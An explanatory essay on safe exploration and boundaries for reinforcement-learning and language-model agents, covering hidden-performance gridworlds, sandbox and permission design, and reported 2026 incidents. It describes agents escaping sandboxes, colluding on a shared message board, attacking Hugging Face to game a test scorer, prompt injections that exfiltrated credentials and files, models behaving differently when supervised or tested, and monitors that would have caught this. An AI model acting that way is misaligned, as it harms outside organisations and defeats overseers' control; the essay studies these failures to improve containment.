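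Leike and colleagues built their gridworlds to expose this kind of gap. Each world has a reward the agent receives and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. In one world, the agent earns points for reaching a goal, and a box stands in its way. The hidden function also deducts points if the agent pushes the box against a wall or into a corner, where it can't be moved back. In another, the agent earns points for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make them all look that way by putting a bucket over its head. Both agents they trained earned high rewards in these worlds but scored badly on the hidden measure.

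The fault in those worlds was in the reward, but engineers could test a limit the same way. They could train the warehouse robot with a cost function that covers shelves and people, and keep a hidden count of the minutes it spends in front of the fire exit. The robot could have no recorded violations while that count rose every day.

However, somebody has to write the hidden function. Leike and colleagues could do so because they had designed the worlds. They acknowledge that in real applications the true measure is only implicit in the behaviour people want, and the designer has no access to it. Engineers who think of the fire exit when writing a hidden test could add it to the cost function instead. Hidden tests are therefore better for finding out how a method copes with an incomplete list. For example, engineers could deliberately leave out a known hazard and see whether a general safeguard,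 such as reversibility, still protects against it.

In a third gridworld, an agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. If engineers count violations only during supervised runs, they will miss behaviour like this.

### What a record of no violations proves

Suppose the cost function is complete, the tests match normal use, and the robot makes 3,000 deliveries without an accident. If the true chance of an accident is p per delivery and the deliveries are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^3000. The highest accident rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

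$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx \frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

The record is therefore compatible with 1,000 accidents in a million deliveries. The true rate may be much lower, but the company can't tell from this record. In general, n clean runs rule out rates above about 3/n. To show that accidents happen less than once in a million deliveries, the company would need about 3 million deliveries without an accident, which would take 41 years at 200 a day.

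Benchmark tests are much shorter. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated each final policy on 128 episodes, which is enough to estimate an average cost. But a rare disaster that never occurred in those 128 episodes could still happen in up to 2.3% of episodes.

The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same throughout. A robot that is still learning changes its policy with every update, so last week's clean runs are weaker evidence of how it will behave today. The deliveries may not be independent either. If the company makes all 3,000 in summer, they provide little information about wet floors in winter.

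*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* argues that a purely statistical guarantee would require an unrealistic amount of data, and uses this to justify formal proofs. A proof can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, though it doesn't eliminate it. With a verified monitor, the engineers can test the assumptions about braking and sensor error directly. They could learn a good deal about the brakes from a few hundred emergency stops on dry and wet floors, with no people nearby.

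## Setting limits for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, runs commands on a computer and uses the results to choose the next command. It may edit code, use a web browser and log in to other services, and it can easily issue a command that nobody has tried in quite that setting. A monitor can prove that a vehicle will stop in time because engineers have equations for how vehicles move, but nobody has equations like that for these agents. Engineers therefore mostly limit what the agent can reach and let it work freely inside those limits.

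### What the agent can reach

Suppose the warehouse company has an agent maintain the software that plans its deliveries. The agent's safe region has several parts.

| Part of the boundary | What it controls | What somebody must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Which files and programs the agent can touch | Which folders the work requires |
| Network access | Which outside services it can contact | Which addresses to permit, and for what |
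| Credentials | Whose accounts it can act through | Which powers to lend it, and for how long |
| Permitted tools | Whether it can, say, search a database or send email | Whether it may only read or also make changes |
| Spending limit | How much money or computing time it can use | How much the company can afford to lose |
| Approval | Which actions wait for a yes | Which actions are risky enough to interrupt somebody |

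The spending limit is the easiest to set. An agent with a $50 prepaid card can spend at most $50, however badly it misunderstands its task. Setting the other limits requires guessing what the work will involve.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company limits its Claude models differently for different users. In the web chat, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and can't access the user's machine. Claude Code, which is for programmers, works on the user's machine. Its sandbox lets it read files and change those in the project folder, but blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, which is for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen and doesn't hold the user's login details. The limits differ partly because users would have to approve exceptions,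 and programmers can usually tell what a command will do but most office workers can't.

### Why a command has no fixed label

The simplest definition of safety labels each state or action as safe or unsafe. But a command that deletes every file whose name ends in .tmp only clears out rubbish in the agent's own working copy, while it destroys a day's work in a folder where an accounting program keeps unsaved invoices under .tmp names. A list of safe commands can't distinguish the two cases, because the command is the same in both.

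Engineers could label the whole state instead, but then the state has to include the contents of the files, whether a backup exists and what the user asked for. For example, reading a file of passwords is part of the job if the user wants the agent to replace them, but a serious breach if the user wanted a spelling check.

Methods that widen a safe region step by step run into trouble too, because they assume that safety changes by at most a known amount, L, per unit of distance. Suppose engineers score commands from 0 for ruinous to 1 for harmless, require a score of at least 0.5, and measure distance by the number of characters that differ. A command that deletes ./data removes a folder in the working copy. Without the dot, it removes a folder of the same name at the top of the disk, which might hold the company's originals. A single character can take the score from 1 to 0, so L is at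 least 1, and a harmless command can certify another at distance d only if

$$1 - 1\times d \ge 0.5$$

That limits d to half a character, so the agent could never certify a second command. A better measure of distance would compare the commands' effects, such as how close each comes to files that matter. But someone has to specify which files matter, just as someone had to know that edges were dangerous at the loading bay.

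Reversibility is a more useful limit for language-model agents than for robots, because engineers can save a copy of a virtual machine before the agent starts and restore it afterwards, recovering anything the agent deleted inside it. But they can't recall an email the agent has sent or take back a password it has revealed to a stranger.

### Asking for approval

Claude Code originally dealt with context by asking the user for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. It could read files freely. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Most of the requests were probably fine, so the 93% isn't an error rate, but a user who approved everything without reading would have made the same decision in about 93% of cases.

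Adding the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because Claude no longer had to ask about work inside it. Anthropic then built auto mode, which automates approvals and catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours before they take effect. If an agent took 2,000 actions a day and overstepped in one of every thousand, auto mode would miss about one overstep every three days.

Approval also fails when somebody has deceived the person giving it. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into running a prompt that looked routine but told Claude Code to send login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Checking whether the agent was following the user's wishes would not have caught this, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the loss, by keeping the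 login details out of reach and blocking the transfer. The boundary was wrong because it gave the agent access to login details that the task didn't require.

Another boundary was wrong even though the software enforced it correctly. Cowork could contact only the addresses on an approved list, which had to include Anthropic's own service because the product runs on it. An outsider reported that instructions hidden in a file could lead Claude to upload a user's documents to a stranger's account on that service. The list's writers had thought of each entry as a destination, but it permitted every function available at that address. Testing whether the software blocked unlisted addresses would never have revealed this mistake. Anthropic fixed it by narrowing the permission to the user's own session.

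### What a sandbox can't teach

Engineers could avoid many of these problems by cutting the agent off from everything, but then, like the warehouse robot in its empty hall, it would learn little about its job. In a sealed copy of the warehouse's software, it can find out whether a change makes the tests pass, but not that the night shift relies on a report it has just removed, or that customers get angry when it emails them twice. A simulated customer can complain only about things its programmers thought of.

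If nothing an agent breaks in a sandbox matters, training there may also reward methods that would do harm elsewhere.

Anthropic accepts the first part of this trade-off for its web chat. The temporary container leaves little that Claude could damage, but it also limits what Claude can do for the user. In other products, engineers open the sandbox a little, and they can do so in stages. Cowork, for example, lets users share a folder for reading only, for reading and writing without deletion, or with full access. But much of what an agent needs comes as a whole service, such as a code library or a search engine, so engineers can't widen access in small steps and measure after each one, as they could on the ramp.

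### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep in sandboxes broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but it gave them a shared service for installing software.

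Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the shared service as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

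According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Over the following week, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Many of the agents had tasks with no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

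The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving anything. But their instructions stated that only the intended method would count, and they inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't actually check the method, so an agent could have submitted its flag days earlier and passed.

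Keeping the agents off the internet was the right boundary, and OpenAI enforced it badly. It had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody had known about. The message board is harder to classify, but it looks more like a wrong boundary. Wijk and colleagues understand that the shared service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI had therefore put a common space where each agent was supposed to be alone, and fixing the service's security flaws would probably not have closed that gap.

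OpenAI also had safeguards that it didn't use. It ran the test without monitoring the agents' written reasoning, and later estimated that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a follow-up experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure was more than 100 times lower when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, so ignorance of what people wanted explains little of their behaviour. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and noted that it served the goal. Another paused, then continued after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to join. OpenAI had given the agents a usable limit in words, but most of them didn't keep to it, and the sandbox didn't stop them.

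The counts of messages and agents are more reliable than the account of motives. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, read most of the transcripts, and they warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report.

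### What the models learned in training

OpenAI traced the message board's history back to 12 May, when one agent first left a note for others during reinforcement learning. It traced the first unintended internet access to 26 May. OpenAI hadn't enabled communication between agents or internet access in many of the training environments.

OpenAI then reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model. As the run went on, agents more often searched for hidden files or grading code and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in the July test. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose. OpenAI believes this began because it had trained some agents to work in teams, and they kept communicating on tasks where they were meant to work alone.

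This is ordinary RL exploration, and going outside the limits sometimes earned a higher reward. The Atari agent that found a gap in its Blocker had the same incentive. A robot that drives off the loading bay gains no reward, so its training discourages another fall. But an agent that finds its test answers outside the sandbox gets a higher score, and the score the training algorithm receives doesn't indicate that the agent left.

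People had a chance to step in. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and disallowed internet access in late May, but the staff who handled an outage of the shared service in early July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, closed one known gap and let the tests resume.

### A misconfigured simulation and an open one

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the tests, all built by the same outside partner, to the open internet. The right boundary therefore existed only in the instructions.

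The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set too wide a boundary for Claude Mythos 5 in an exercise in retrieving a flag from a simulated network. It deliberately gave the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). No barrier failed, because the boundary included the whole public internet and left only the model's own judgement to separate permitted targets from forbidden ones. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard.

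Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Correct settings would have prevented the four misconfigured cases but would not have fixed either fault. In a separate case, which Anthropic rated as low in severity, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. This is another case in which the boundary was right but its enforcement was faulty.

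Finding the violations was difficult too. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It has since added a classifier for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so Anthropic doesn't have to rely on finding the violation months later.

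### Sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses

Enforcement sometimes fails, so it helps to know what a model does when it notices a gap. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. They placed a file, a set of login details or an imitation internet service outside the sandbox as bait that would help with the task. The task descriptions included temptations such as urgency, but never gave permission to leave. A second, stronger sandbox surrounded the whole test. 杨 (2026) reports more than 1,700 scenarios in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report on the results.

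| Model | Share of scenarios in which it used outside resources without good justification |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% |

Anthropic doesn't yet fully know why the newer models did so much better, though training on tasks with boundaries may have helped.

*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios. The two sets of figures differ so much because Anthropic separately counts reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without justification. Counting attempts to reach outside requires little more than a record of which files and addresses the model tried, while counting unjustified use requires someone to judge whether the user would have minded.

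The models seem to have tried to reach outside the sandbox partly because they had to guess where its boundary was. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, and asked the model to stop and report if it lacked access, these attempts fell by 68–96%. With these instructions, the newest models made such attempts in about 2% of scenarios or less. Writing the instructions required a few facts about the sandbox, but no theory of what users value. Missing instructions can't explain the remaining attempts, because the models had been told the rules.

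O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. With all three measures in place, unjustified use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each model went through 1,700 scenarios, a score of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.18%. The scenarios are also artificial, so neither figure measures the rate in ordinary use.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In Anthropic's general behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These audits are separate from the sandbox test, but they make its low scores harder to interpret. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic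 says very little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

### Exploration that follows the agent's aims

With epsilon-greedy exploration, engineers can consider the safety of the policy and of its random moves separately. If the policy is safe without random moves, and an occasional random move does no serious harm in the environment, then exploration is safe on average. Some alignment researchers argue that learned exploration can't be separated this way, because the same policy pursues the goal and decides what to explore. Its exploration therefore depends on the aims it has learned.

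They add that such an agent will look for information that helps it pursue its current aim, but has no reason to look for information that would correct that aim. Suppose an agent trains in small mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit, and it learns to seek green arrows. In a larger maze where the arrow is away from the exit, it may explore efficiently and go straight to the arrow. It won't also try the exit to find out which of the two its designers meant. Better exploration makes this agent more capable without making its goal more accurate.

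Critics reply that the policy's aims can affect only exploration within an episode, which agents have done for years without causing alarm. The training algorithm still controls exploration across episodes. On this view, preventing accidents and preventing bad aims are nearly unrelated problems.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that division is less clear. The agents had separate tasks and runs, but they shared a message board, so one run could produce information that helped only the others. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn how the scorer reacted. In effect, hundreds of agents were exploring across episodes, following a rule that no engineer had written. Nearly all of this exploration was aimed at passing the test, and very little at finding out what OpenAI wanted. The critics could fairly answer that this was an evaluation,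 so no training algorithm was updating the agents, and that the message board had simply joined many episodes into one.

### Shaping motives as well as actions

METR wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind their agents' most serious misbehaviour and how training produced those motives, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Some alignment researchers would go further and shape motives during training. They distinguish the actions a model explores from the motives it explores, meaning why it acts and how it sees itself while acting. By motives they mean patterns in the network that shape the model's character across many situations, and they don't claim that the model has feelings.

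Suppose two copies of a model exploit the same loophole in a coding test. One reasons that the test is broken and it is doing its best with it, while the other reasons that it can outwit the graders. Both get the same reward, so training strengthens both kinds of reasoning, though the two copies may behave very differently on their next task. Developers could try to favour the first kind by changing the instructions, discarding runs with bad reasoning, adjusting the network's internal activity or giving the model a way to report a broken task. Proponents expect training to work against these measures less than against a ban on the loophole, because the model can still earn the reward.

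Models trained to write insecure code became hostile or deceptive on unrelated topics, but this largely disappeared when the training requests said the code was for teaching. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in its training environments also misbehaved in other tests. Instructions that presented the cheating as acceptable changed how far the misbehaviour spread, even when the models cheated as much as before. In another experiment, models trained only on correct solutions still became more likely to cheat if the reasoning in those solutions focused on exploits.

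None of these experiments separates motives from everything else the changes affected, as the proponents admit. A model may also learn to describe its motives differently without any change in what drives its behaviour. And a model that understands its training could choose what to explore to preserve its existing motives.

A more practical objection is that developers would still need the sandbox, because an agent that breaks into a company's servers does the same damage whether it sees itself as helpful or cunning. They would also have to decide which motives are good, which is closer to writing down what people value than listing permitted addresses is.

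Giving the model a way to report broken tasks is the least speculative part of the proposal, because it changes the available actions regardless of its effect on the model's motives. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company considers the lack of a safe way out of impossible tasks one cause of the July incident.
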